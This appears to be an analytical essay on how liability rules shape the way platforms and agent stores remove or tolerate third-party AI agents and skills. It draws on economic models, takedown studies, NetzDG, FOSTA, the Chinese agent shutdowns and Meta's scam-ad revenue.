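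That figure is slightly above 9, the part of the benefit that the platform ignores, because the platform pays only if the agent was harmless, which is true 95% of the time at the threshold. An appeal could have a similar effect to a fine if the platform loses money or customers when the appeal succeeds.

| Rule | Margin *m* | Liability *L* | Penalty *w* | Platform removes above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
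| Full liability | 1 | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Near-immunity | 1 | 5 | 0 | 20% |
| Full liability and a penalty for wrongful removal | 1 | 200 | 9.5 | 5% |
| Near-immunity and the same penalty | 1 | 5 | 9.5 | 72% |
| Partial liability | 1 | 20 | 0 | 5% |

The fourth row shows why developers should not be protected from removal unless the platform is also held responsible for harm. Without that responsibility, a platform that already tolerated too much harm would tolerate far more.

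Partial liability needs only a single payment to produce the right outcome, but the size of that payment depends on the platform's margin. If the platform earns 0.1 from a free skill and 5 from a subscription agent, its liability would have to be 2 for the skill and 100 for the agent, even if both could do the same harm. A court would struggle to explain that difference to the victims. The penalty also has to vary with how much of the benefit the platform already receives.

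### Checking, reputation and unknown risks

In the model, the platform can only keep or remove an agent, but a real platform can also investigate. Suppose a perfectly accurate check costs 1. Checking is better than keeping the agent unchecked if *p* × (*h* − *b*) is more than 1, and better than removing it unchecked if (1 − *p*) × *b* is more than 1. It would therefore be best for society if the platform checked every agent whose probability of harm is between about 0.5% and 90%.

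A platform with a margin of 1 would not check any of them, because even an agent that proved harmless would only earn back the cost of the check. The penalty for wrongful removal changes this too. With full liability and a penalty of 9.5, the platform would want to check almost exactly the agents that society wants it to check. So the penalty can give a platform a reason to find out whether an agent is harmless, as well as a reason to remove fewer agents.

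The law can also unintentionally discourage platforms from checking. In 1991 a US court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory publication it neither knew nor had reason to know about. In 1995 a New York court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. This made it safest not to moderate at all, a problem the law professor Eric Goldman calls the "moderator's dilemma". Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 partly to remove this problem. The EU's Digital Services Act addresses it by providing that a platform does not lose its protection from liability merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith. An agent provider without such protection might prefer to keep no logs.

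The model also omits reputation, which raises *L* if users can see a harm and trace it to the platform, and raises *w* if developers leave after unfair removals.

No one knows *p* for a new kind of agent either. The platform may have to estimate it from a few weeks of use, and the developer can change the agent afterwards. A regulator usually knows even less, so it will struggle to tell a platform that misjudged the risk from one that did not care.

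### Collateral censorship

The 0.5% threshold is an example of what lawyers call collateral censorship. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin used the term in 1999 for what happens when the state holds one private party liable for another's speech and the first party can block it. Because the first party gains little from the speech and risks a lot by allowing it, it blocks lawful speech too. Wu agrees in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* that the law is right to limit intermediaries' liability for the speech they carry.

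*An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) models this argument mathematically. The platform knows only the probability that each item is harmful, and it can leave the item up, take it down or pay to find out for certain. Full liability makes the platform remove too much when it is uncertain about harm and receives only part of an item's benefit. If either condition is absent, full liability works well. Immunity can lead the platform to keep harmful material that is profitable or remove useful material that earns it nothing.

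The theory fits some agents better than others. When an agent sends messages for its user, blocking it may silence the user, which is Balkin's concern. Blocking a kettle purchase is not censorship in the ordinary sense, but the platform has the same incentive to block. That incentive is weaker for a provider whose subscribers pay for the agent, because the provider receives more of the benefit. With a margin of 5 and full liability, its threshold for blocking is 2.5%. A store that lists free skills earns almost nothing from any one of them, so full liability gives it a strong incentive to remove a skill at the first sign of trouble.

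Notice and takedown can avoid the problem only if complaints are honest, because then the person who complains has already done some of the checking. A competitor can easily report the two developers' shopping agent, and if people report harmless agents as readily as harmful ones, the reports don't help the store tell them apart. The reports still put the store on notice, so it faces much the same risk as under full liability and has the same reason to remove too much.

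### Should a platform pay when the developer can't?

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models harmful and safe firms, such as developers, that reach users through a platform. The platform can deter harmful firms by raising its price, or it can spend money to find and block them. If firms can pay for all the harm they cause, the platform need not be liable, because harmful firms stay away on their own. Making the platform liable can help when firms are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay for all that harm.

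The platform's share should often be less than the full harm, as a numerical version of their model shows. Suppose a harmful developer gains 30 from each transaction and causes damage of 100 half the time. A safe developer gains 20 and causes no damage. Neither can pay damages, and the platform charges both a fee of 20. Society loses an average of 50 − 30 = 20 on each of the harmful developer's transactions. If the platform had to pay the full 100, it would expect to lose 50 − 20 = 30 on each of these transactions and would spend too much preventing them. If it had to pay 80, it would expect to lose 40 − 20 = 20, the same as society's loss.

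An upfront fee could help keep harmful developers out. Suppose the store replaces its fee per transaction with a non-refundable application fee of 19, and catches 40% of harmful developers before they do business. For simplicity, assume each developer makes one transaction. A harmful developer then expects to gain 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is less than the fee, and stays away. A safe developer still gains 1 after paying the fee. The store has to keep checking, because a harmful developer with no risk of being caught would gain 30 and pay the fee. The fee would also keep out hobbyists who give useful skills away.

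Consent matters in this model because shoppers who fear bad products pay less or buy elsewhere, which gives a retail site its own reason to check sellers. Hua and Spier find that platform liability is unnecessary, and may even do damage, if shoppers can see how carefully the site checks and take all the harm into account. If shoppers cannot see the checks, liability is useful even when they understand the risks perfectly.

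Someone who installs a skill from an agent store is usually in that second position, because she cannot tell how thoroughly the store examined it. Once she lets an agent buy without asking, she also stops approving each purchase, so her own caution protects her less. The case for making the platform liable therefore gets stronger as agents become more autonomous.

Hua and Spier conclude that a platform's liability should stay the same or rise if it sometimes blocks safe firms by mistake. Grimmelmann and Zhang's model suggests the opposite. The conclusions differ largely because of how much of the benefit the platform receives. Hua and Spier's platform sets its fee high enough to take a safe firm's whole gain, so it already has a strong reason not to block one. Grimmelmann and Zhang's platform receives only part of the benefit. A store that charges developers nothing resembles Grimmelmann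 and Zhang's platform, while a provider that takes a large commission on each sale is closer to Hua and Spier's.

Platform liability may also change how careful developers are. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models a platform that can choose how to share liability with its sellers. The platform takes none, because taking a share would make the sellers invest less in safety. Forcing it to take a share can help or hurt consumers. It is more likely to help if the platform has little market power or faces competition, and less likely if the platform sells its own products. The last condition matters for agents because several of the companies that could supervise them also offer their own.

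### Who decides what is unlawful?

In all these models, an agent is either harmful or harmless, and the problem is how to make the platform find out which. Critics of private enforcement object that somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, and that a company is the wrong body to do it. A court hears both sides, gives reasons and has no stake in the result, whereas a store may remove an agent without any of these safeguards, even if the two developers lose their whole income. Van Loo sees the advantages of delegation but warns that a badly designed scheme would create a large area of unaccountable authority.

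A platform can fairly claim the same freedom as a shop to choose its suppliers without a trial when it is enforcing its own preferences and developers can go to other platforms. That claim is much weaker when a government has told the platform what to remove, because the state then gets the result of a ban without having to prove its case. It is weaker still if one platform controls access to most users.

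Some legal systems avoid the problem by keeping the decision with the state. Stanford CIS, an internet policy centre at Stanford Law School, notes that courts and legislatures outside the United States quite often keep platforms from deciding which speech is illegal. A law can do this by requiring a platform to remove material only when a court orders it. The centre also points out that rules requiring large numbers of moderators make it harder for new companies to compete with the largest platforms.

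The discount skill sends out more addresses every day it stays up, so a court order would come far too late. The store would have to act first and hear from the skill's author afterwards. A court order makes more sense for the hidden commission, where the facts are open to dispute and each day of delay costs a user a few pounds at most.

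## How often do platforms remove what they should leave up?

A store that removes skills before hearing from their authors will sometimes remove a harmless one. There is little data on how often this happens with agents, but researchers have studied the same mistake with websites, videos and comments for more than twenty years. Platforms often accept baseless complaints, especially when the person affected doesn't reply. The overall error rate is much harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from doubtful complaints and successful appeals rather than checks on what platforms removed.

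### Complaints that should have failed

The most direct test is to send a company a complaint that it should reject. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes such a test of ten internet providers by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The group posted an 1871 text by the Dutch writer Multatuli, who died in 1887, with a line at the bottom saying the work was in the public domain. A few weeks later, the group wrote to the providers from a Hotmail address to claim the copyright, posing as the legal adviser to a society it had invented.

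Seven of the ten providers removed the text. One took only three hours and told its customer that the infringement was "a fact". Another sent the complainant the customer's address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked. Two made him fill in a questionnaire, then accepted one that gave a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall. Of the three providers that left the text up, one never dealt with the complaint. The other two resisted it, UPC because it could not verify the sender and XS4ALL because it had looked at the page.

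The test probably overstates how often real customers lose their pages, because the fictional customer never answered the providers' messages. One of the seven had told the complainant to go to the police or the courts if the customer claimed to have permission. But many real users stay silent too. In a 2019 survey of 1,296 people by Jon Penney, only 34% said they would challenge a removal they thought mistaken, according to a review by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021).

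A smaller test in 2003 suggests that formal requirements for complaints make some difference. Oxford researchers posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* with one British and one American provider, then sent each a copyright complaint from a fictitious foundation. The British provider removed the text within a day. The American provider first asked for the declaration of good faith that US copyright law requires. The researchers stopped there, so the test doesn't show whether a false declaration would have worked.

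Rishabh Dara ran a more varied experiment in India in 2011. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Chilling Effects and Frozen Words* explains that new rules there gave companies 36 hours to act on a complaint or lose their protection from liability. Dara sent flawed notices to seven prominent companies and varied the details to see which mattered. Six removed more than they should have. The Centre, an Indian research group that ran the project with Google India, reports that companies tended to spend their lawyers' time on material that was commercially important to them. A store would have the same reason not to have its lawyers review a complaint against a free skill.

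Under the Indian rules, nobody had to tell the author about the removal, and the author had no way to get the material restored. India's Supreme Court narrowed the rules in 2015, so a private complaint alone no longer obliged a company to act.

### How many real complaints are bad?

Sending a company fake complaints shows how it treats bad notices, but not how many of the notices it receives are bad. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) took random samples from more than 108 million copyright requests that companies had passed to a public archive over six months. Most of the requests concerned Google's web search. Graduate legal researchers examined the sampled requests by hand.

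Nearly 30% of the web search requests were questionable, but some defects were much more serious than others. One request in 25 targeted material that was not the work the sender named. On that basis, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests were mistaken. Another 15% did not clearly identify the work or the alleged copy, and about 7% raised a question of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. The 30% figure is not the share of removals that were mistakes, because a vaguely worded request can still point to a pirated film.

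Requests to Google's image search looked even worse, with 70% raising serious questions. But one person sent 53% of the sample, and all of her requests were probably invalid. Without her requests, the questionable share falls to about 36%.

Most of these doubtful requests probably succeeded, since Google acted on 97.5% of all requests at the time, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. Karaganis told the site that human senders made more mistakes than automated ones, but that automation had increased the volume so much that hardly anyone still looked at the material.

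Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample consisted mainly of notices to Google, which also helped pay for the research. Urban and her colleagues disclosed the funding and stated that no funder influenced the work. The objection about the sample is stronger, because they found in interviews that most services received relatively few notices and still had people review them. Google's results may therefore not apply to a small agent store.

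Other audits give lower error rates for genuine copyright claims. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren examined removal requests against 9,890 Israeli web addresses. They judged at least 88% of the copyright requests clearly justified and 5% probably unjustified. But two-thirds of all the requests were not about copyright, and most of those came from a single sender who complained of damage to a reputation. In both studies, one prolific complainant accounted for much of the abuse. A store could avoid many mistakes by checking who sends its complaints, without having to examine more skills.

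The Stanford review, whose author used to handle removals at Google, notes that many researchers in this field have a particular interest in free expression. It says more data from copyright holders and victims of defamation would be welcome. Such data might also show how often companies wrongly leave material up.

The number of requests has since grown greatly. Van der Sar, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, counted 544 million web addresses reported to Google Search in May 2026. Between early May and late November, senders reported 3.4 billion. About a third of these were not in Google's index, and Google removed roughly 96% of the rest. That is close to the earlier 97.5%, but the data do not show how many of the requests were valid. Google also accepts complaints about pages it has not yet indexed and blocks those pages in advance, so a mistaken complaint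 can hide a page before any searcher has seen it.

### YouTube's billions of claims

YouTube publishes better figures on disputes. Its Content ID system compares uploaded videos with files that approved copyright holders supply. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that 4,454 copyright holders used the system that year and accounted for more than 99% of all copyright actions on the site.

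Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67% of those disputes. That is about 8.7 million successful disputes, or roughly 0.35% of all claims. This figure counts only mistakes that somebody contested, so it is not the overall error rate.

A successful dispute doesn't always prove that the claim was wrong. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that uploaders win when the claimant withdraws or fails to answer in time. Some claimants may have had a good case but not thought it worth pursuing. In 2025, nearly 10,700 claims reached the point where the copyright holder had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1% of them led to a lawsuit.

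A failed appeal is weak evidence that the removal was correct. In October 2026 a company called Media Nov Records used an automated tool to claim Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter, explaining that the video had no revenue and no views. The video actually had 125,000 views.

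A French government survey published in 2020 is more useful because it covered ordinary internet users, including those who had never appealed. A third had shared other people's audio or video on platforms, and 13% of that group had had at least one upload blocked. Of those blocked, 58% challenged the most recent decision, and 56% of the challenges succeeded. According to the Stanford review, this means platforms had wrongly blocked more than 700,000 people in France. That figure also leaves out people who were wrongly blocked but didn't complain.

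People seem more willing to object when they lose more. In 2025 uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID. Over 90% of Content ID claims leave the video online and send its advertising revenue to the copyright holder, whereas a web form request takes the video down. The web form is also open to everyone and attracts more abuse. YouTube judged more than 6% of removal requests made through the form to be probable false claims of ownership, so part of the difference in objection rates must come from less valid complaints.

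Automated matching can be at least as accurate as a person. In 2024 uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated Content ID claims and 1.13% of manual ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. But Content ID has an unusually easy task because it can compare a video with a reference file. Platforms have no such file for checking whether a shopping agent is favouring one retailer.

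### Germany's disputed experiment

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) was a natural test of whether heavy liability causes over-removal. From January 2018, it required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and normally gave them up to seven days for harder cases. Fines could reach €50 million, but there was no fine for removing a lawful post. Under the threshold model, this should have led platforms to remove too much.

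The first reports seemed to contradict this prediction. In the first half of 2018, YouTube acted on 27.1% of the items reported under the law, Facebook on 21.2% and Twitter on 10.8%, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. For the first half of 2022, the German campaign group HateAid found rates of 13.4% for Facebook and 14.3% for Twitter. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist material online, concluded that the law had not forced platforms to "take down, ask later".

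But a platform with a low removal rate can still remove many lawful items. In the 2022 period, users reported 170,233 items to Facebook, and the company removed 22,826. If only 5% of the reported items were unlawful, Facebook removed at least 14,000 lawful ones. If 30% were unlawful, every removal could have been correct, and Facebook would still have left up more than 28,000 unlawful items. We cannot tell from the reports which percentage is closer to the truth.

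The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) examined comments that had disappeared from Facebook and YouTube. The think tank monitored 60 of the largest political and media pages on the two platforms in France, Germany and Sweden, for two weeks per country in June and July 2023. Its software collected new comments every eight to ten minutes, nearly 1.3 million in all, and recorded that 43,497 later disappeared. Legal experts then assessed random samples of 1,000 deleted comments per platform in France and Germany, and all the deleted comments in Sweden, just over 800 per platform.

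| Pages monitored | Comments that disappeared | Lawful share of deleted comments | Lawful comments lost per 1,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 6 |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 113 |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 11 |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 63 |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4 |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 39 |

Although 99.7% of the comments deleted from the German Facebook pages were lawful, they made up only about six in every thousand comments on those pages. The rate on German YouTube channels was nearly twenty times as high. The think tank suggests that NetzDG may explain why Germany had the highest share of lawful comments among its deletions.

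The data support that explanation only weakly. The software could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. Lawful comments also made up most deletions in France and Sweden, where NetzDG did not apply, and the French Facebook pages lost comments at twice the German rate. However, the French sample may be unusual because it covered the riots after police killed a 17-year-old.

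Lawful comments can still be harmful. The researchers counted spam as lawful, and it made up 29.5% of the deleted comments on the Swedish Facebook pages. Most readers would want spam removed. But in every sample, more than half of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion, without insults, hatred or advertising.

The platforms' own rules better explain why studies of the same law reached different conclusions. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, found that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all checked a reported post against their own rules first. They considered German law only if the post passed that check and the user had complained under NetzDG. They removed a post worldwide if it broke their rules, but could limit the block to Germany if it broke only German law. A platform could therefore delete many lawful comments while accepting few complaints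 under NetzDG.

Facebook received only 886 complaints under Germany's NetzDG in the first half of 2018, against almost 215,000 at YouTube and 265,000 at Twitter. Facebook had put its complaint form next to its company information, away from the posts, and warned users that a false statement could be punishable. Facebook also reported that it had itself found between 88.8% and 94.8% of the content it acted on from April to September 2023. The NetzDG process begins with a user's complaint, so it cannot directly explain those removals.

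It may still have had an indirect effect. Heldt points out that a platform can save money by widening its rules until they cover several countries' laws. The platform could then remove a Swede's comment because of a German statute, even though the comment is lawful in Sweden. None of the published figures can measure this effect.

The question now concerns the Digital Services Act, which applies in all three countries. Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law* explains that YouTube stopped applying NetzDG on 25 August 2023 because EU law takes precedence. *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights* (Alkiviadou, 2025) argues that both laws endanger free expression by delegating moderation to private companies. Repeating the 2023 count would help test this claim, especially if the platforms disclosed who had deleted each comment.

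Agent stores also have rules that go well beyond the law. For example, OpenAI's plugin store lets plugins sell only physical goods, although selling digital subscriptions is legal. A government that counted only removals for illegality would miss every developer whom that rule excludes.

### Closing a whole section

A platform can stop making individual judgements if it finds them too risky. In March 2018, the US Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The act removed Section 230 protection against certain claims about sex trafficking and made it a federal crime, with up to ten years in prison, to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

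Craigslist, a classified advertising site, closed its American personals section within days of the Senate's vote, before the president signed the law. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. The closure affected people looking for ordinary dates as well as people selling sex. Reddit closed several forums about paid sexual services around the same time.

The threshold model predicts this result. Personal ads on Craigslist were free, while the possible penalty included prison. Craigslist had no reason to work out which ads were lawful, because even a small remaining risk outweighed the value of the whole section.

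The threat turned out to be smaller than it looked. Federal auditors found that prosecutors had used the new offence only once by March 2021, and in 2023 an appeals court interpreted it narrowly, as covering people who aid and abet prostitution. By then the personals section had been closed for five years. The damage was mainly ads that people never got to post, so an audit of individual removals would have missed nearly all of it.

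### Doubao and Qwen withdraw their agents

ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's most popular AI apps, had let users create personalised agents. Doubao announced that it would shut down its agent feature on 15 July 2026. Qwen disabled humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its wider agent functions on 15 July, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026).

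Both features resembled Craigslist's personals section in that a company closed them to everyone. But they are only a rough precedent for consumer agents, because many users valued the withdrawn agents as companions rather than for running errands. No comparably broad withdrawal of shopping or booking agents is known.

The timing of Doubao's and Qwen's decisions to shut down personalized agents suggests a response to China's interim measures on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate human traits and communication styles to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that platforms must set up systems against addiction, verify the identity of minors and review content strictly. The rules do not require a platform to close its agent feature,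 and they exclude some services, including customer service bots and workplace assistants.

Some of the agents the two companies removed may not have been covered by the regulation. A user who had built one to tidy up her work emails, for example, would have lost it too. Neither company has published a breakdown of what its users had built, so the share of harmless agents is unknown.

The regulation may not have been the only reason for the closure. Doubao called the closure a "product adjustment". Liu Dingding, an internet commentator whom Ma and Zhang interviewed for the state-run Global Times, thought the companies wanted to prevent misuse by third parties and to spend less on features with limited commercial prospects. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, before the rules took effect.

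These explanations are compatible. Checking users' ages and reviewing every user-made agent costs money, and a company will pay for it only if the feature earns enough. If user-made agents brought in little revenue, a modest new duty could have been enough for a company to close them, while the same duty might have led it to improve its checks on a profitable product. It is therefore hard to tell how much the closures reflect over-removal caused by the law and how much they reflect ordinary business decisions that the law brought forward.

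Regulators and platforms had also been removing agents one by one. On 26 June, Shanghai's internet office announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant agents from local platforms. One company, MiniMax, took down agents that helped people bet on sports. Ma and Zhang mention others that impersonated official bodies or collected personal data without permission. Some of these removals were clearly justified, but without a list of the agents or a sample to check, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 14,000 were removed correctly.

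### What users lose with an agent

The closures affected users' saved data as well as their access to a feature. Qwen's users could no longer open their agents' settings or the conversations stored in the app. Doubao gave its users until 15 October to view and export their agents' information and chat histories, after which it would permanently delete the data. Tencent's earlier removal had led to protests over lost chat histories, and some of Doubao's and Qwen's users complained about losing a long-term companion.

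An export of old conversations helps, but it doesn't replace a working agent. The user of the shopping agent might save her spending limit, delivery address and past purchases, but she would still have to find another agent that could read the file, connect it to her accounts and check that it followed the old limits. If the first agent had been halfway through returning a faulty kettle, she might also miss the retailer's deadline.

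Mistakenly removing an agent does more harm than mistakenly removing most posts. When YouTube restores a video, its uploader may have lost little more than views. An agent restored after three weeks may have missed a bill payment or a booking, and its users may have switched to another one. The loss *B* from blocking a harmless agent therefore grows as people come to depend on it, but the platform's share of that loss may stay small.

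The developer of a popular agent is more likely to appeal a removal than someone whose comment was taken down, because her income depends on the agent. The author of a free skill has much less reason to appeal, and her users may not learn why the skill has gone. The low dispute rates for videos are therefore a poor guide to commercial agents, but they could be a reasonable guide to hobbyists' skills.

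Platforms will probably receive much the same bad complaints about agents as they do about other content. In a 2006 study of copyright removals from Google's services, Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter found that 55% of the notices involved disputes between competitors. If a rival reported the two developers' shopping agent for hidden commissions, the store's reviewer would find the complaint harder to check than the one sent to the Dutch providers, which they could have settled by reading the whole page.

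Platforms have more options with an agent than with a comment. A store can stop new installations while existing users keep the agent, or hold back a changed tool, as OpenAI does with plugins. An agent provider can switch off payments but leave price comparison running. Content ID shows that companies will use a milder measure than removal on a huge scale when it suits them, although that measure also earns money for the copyright holder and YouTube. None of these milder measures would be enough for the discount skill that leaks addresses, because existing users remain exposed until the skill stops running.

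## Why do platforms leave known harms in place?

The same company can delete lawful comments and keep running ads that it strongly suspects are scams. Platforms miss some scams by mistake, but a platform may also have little reason to act because it earns money from the wrongdoer, the legal penalties are light, checking costs too much, or the victims are not its customers. Internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, give the best evidence that revenue matters. Revenue is not the only cause, since harmful browser extensions have stayed for years in a store that earns almost nothing from them.

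### What Meta knew about scam ads

In November 2025 Reuters began publishing articles based on these documents, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces. Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and users saw 15 billion of them a day. Meta therefore earned just over a tenth of a cent per view, while a victim could lose thousands of dollars.

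Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If we weigh the two kinds of error as before, that threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much damage as keeping a fraudulent one. That ratio is hard to believe for society as a whole, though it might be true for Meta's own finances.

Besides bans, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more in its ad auctions so that they would win fewer of them. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

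Stone also said the documents gave a "selective view" of Meta's work against fraud. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give the lower figure Meta had later reached. His objection is a good reason to distrust the $16 billion total, but it matters less for judging how Meta treated advertisers it had already flagged.

### Revenue from the wrongdoer

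Meta was more lenient with advertisers who spent more. A small advertiser needed at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active.

Meta also limited the revenue it could lose to enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. That was less than 4% of the roughly $3.5 billion Meta was earning every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, and the limit also had to cover lost revenue from honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, although the manager in charge had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

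The clearest test came from China, where companies can advertise to foreigners on Meta's platforms although Chinese citizens cannot use them. Meta showed that it could halve the problem in the second half of 2024, when a special team cut the share of its Chinese revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

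In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had produced $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. Most of the spending came from accounts that had special protection through Meta's partner agencies. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish those agencies, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

Meta estimated that checking every advertiser's identity would cost about $2 billion. Blocking advertisers who remained unverified could cost it up to 4.8% of revenue, or about $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. The lost revenue could therefore be almost four times the cost of the checks, though some of it would come from honest businesses that never completed the process rather than from wrongdoing.

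An agent provider's incentives would depend on how it charges. Suppose a shopping agent pays £40 to a fake shop for a kettle that never arrives:

| How the provider earns | What it gains from the fake sale | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription | Nothing extra | The user cancels |
| 5% commission | £2 | The user cancels or claims the commission back |
| Paid placement | The fake shop's bid, perhaps £10 | The user cancels, and honest shops stop bidding |

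Paid placement is the most dangerous of the three because a fraudster can afford to bid more. On a £40 kettle, an honest shop that makes £8 cannot pay more than that to win the sale, while a shop that sends nothing can pay almost the full £40. If the provider copied Meta by charging suspected fraudsters extra, it would have to multiply their price by about five before honest shops could reliably outbid them. A provider that sells placement therefore needs to check sellers before it lets them bid.

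### Immunity and affordable fines

Meta compared its income from scams with what the law might cost it. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion, and according to a November 2024 document, six months' revenue from the riskiest ads almost certainly exceeded any settlement. But another analysis found that European and British rules making Meta liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion.

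The threat of a larger penalty got Meta to act in Taiwan. After Meta failed to satisfy regulators there, they ordered platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and it hurried to comply before the deadline. In 2025 Meta paid only about $590,000 for four violations, so the threat seems to have mattered more than the actual fines.

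Taiwan's government says that investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%. Advertiser verification probably caused only part of the drop, since Taiwan also scanned ads with its own AI system and opened a portal for complaints. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. Much of the harm moved elsewhere, because Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries.

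A legal threat can instead lead a platform to clean up what the regulator sees. Japanese officials were judging how well Meta dealt with scams by searching its public ad database. Meta's staff ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found, until the searches returned almost none. The deletions also removed those ads from Facebook and Instagram, as Stone replied, but they made the searches a poor guide to how many other scams remained.

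In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *Calise v. Meta* (2024) that Section 230 barred users' negligence claims over scam ads, but not claims that Meta had broken its promises to them. After the Reuters articles, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, and three people who said they had lost money to crypto scams sued in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

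Rhode Island's lawsuit accuses Meta of helping to create scam ads as well as profiting from them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*. That allegation matters because Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz had tested Meta's checks with ads that asked users if they wanted to earn 10% a week. Meta's software offered him ten AI-generated variants, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". An agent provider could face the same argument if its model wrote a misleading sales message for a developer.

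The European Union gives Meta no comparable immunity, yet the scams continued there too. The European Commission began investigating in April 2024 and announced on 3 December 2026 its preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk from scam ads stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Commission suggested verifying advertisers and making it easier to report large numbers of ads.

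A final EU decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or almost $10 billion at 2024 levels. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The maximum fine would exceed a year's income from the riskiest ads, but a company that expects several years of argument and a much smaller final fine may still find it cheaper to wait.

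### The cost of review

Online marketplaces have similar trouble with unsafe goods, and the European Commission's cases suggest that too little checking is a large part of it. For the Commission's case against Temu, an independent organisation bought and tested products from the site. A "very high percentage" of the chargers it tested failed basic safety tests, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could choke a child. The organisation chose which products to buy, so its results do not give the failure rate for the whole site.

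The Commission fined Temu in May 2026 for underestimating these risks. In October it accepted Temu's plan to measure them properly (*EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment.

A second case concerns the quality of Temu's checks. On 17 November the Commission took the preliminary view that Temu required test reports for only a very small share of products and often did not read the reports it did require. It also found that Temu had classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as risky without giving them priority for physical checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). Starting with the categories it has already marked as risky is one of the cheaper improvements a company can make to its checks.

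AliExpress, another marketplace, received a larger fine of €550 million in July. The Commission found that AliExpress had too few moderators for their workload and had overestimated how well its system worked. Some illegal products stayed online for several weeks after AliExpress had detected them. Sellers avoided checks by listing products in the wrong category, and some shops stayed open after AliExpress had sanctioned them.

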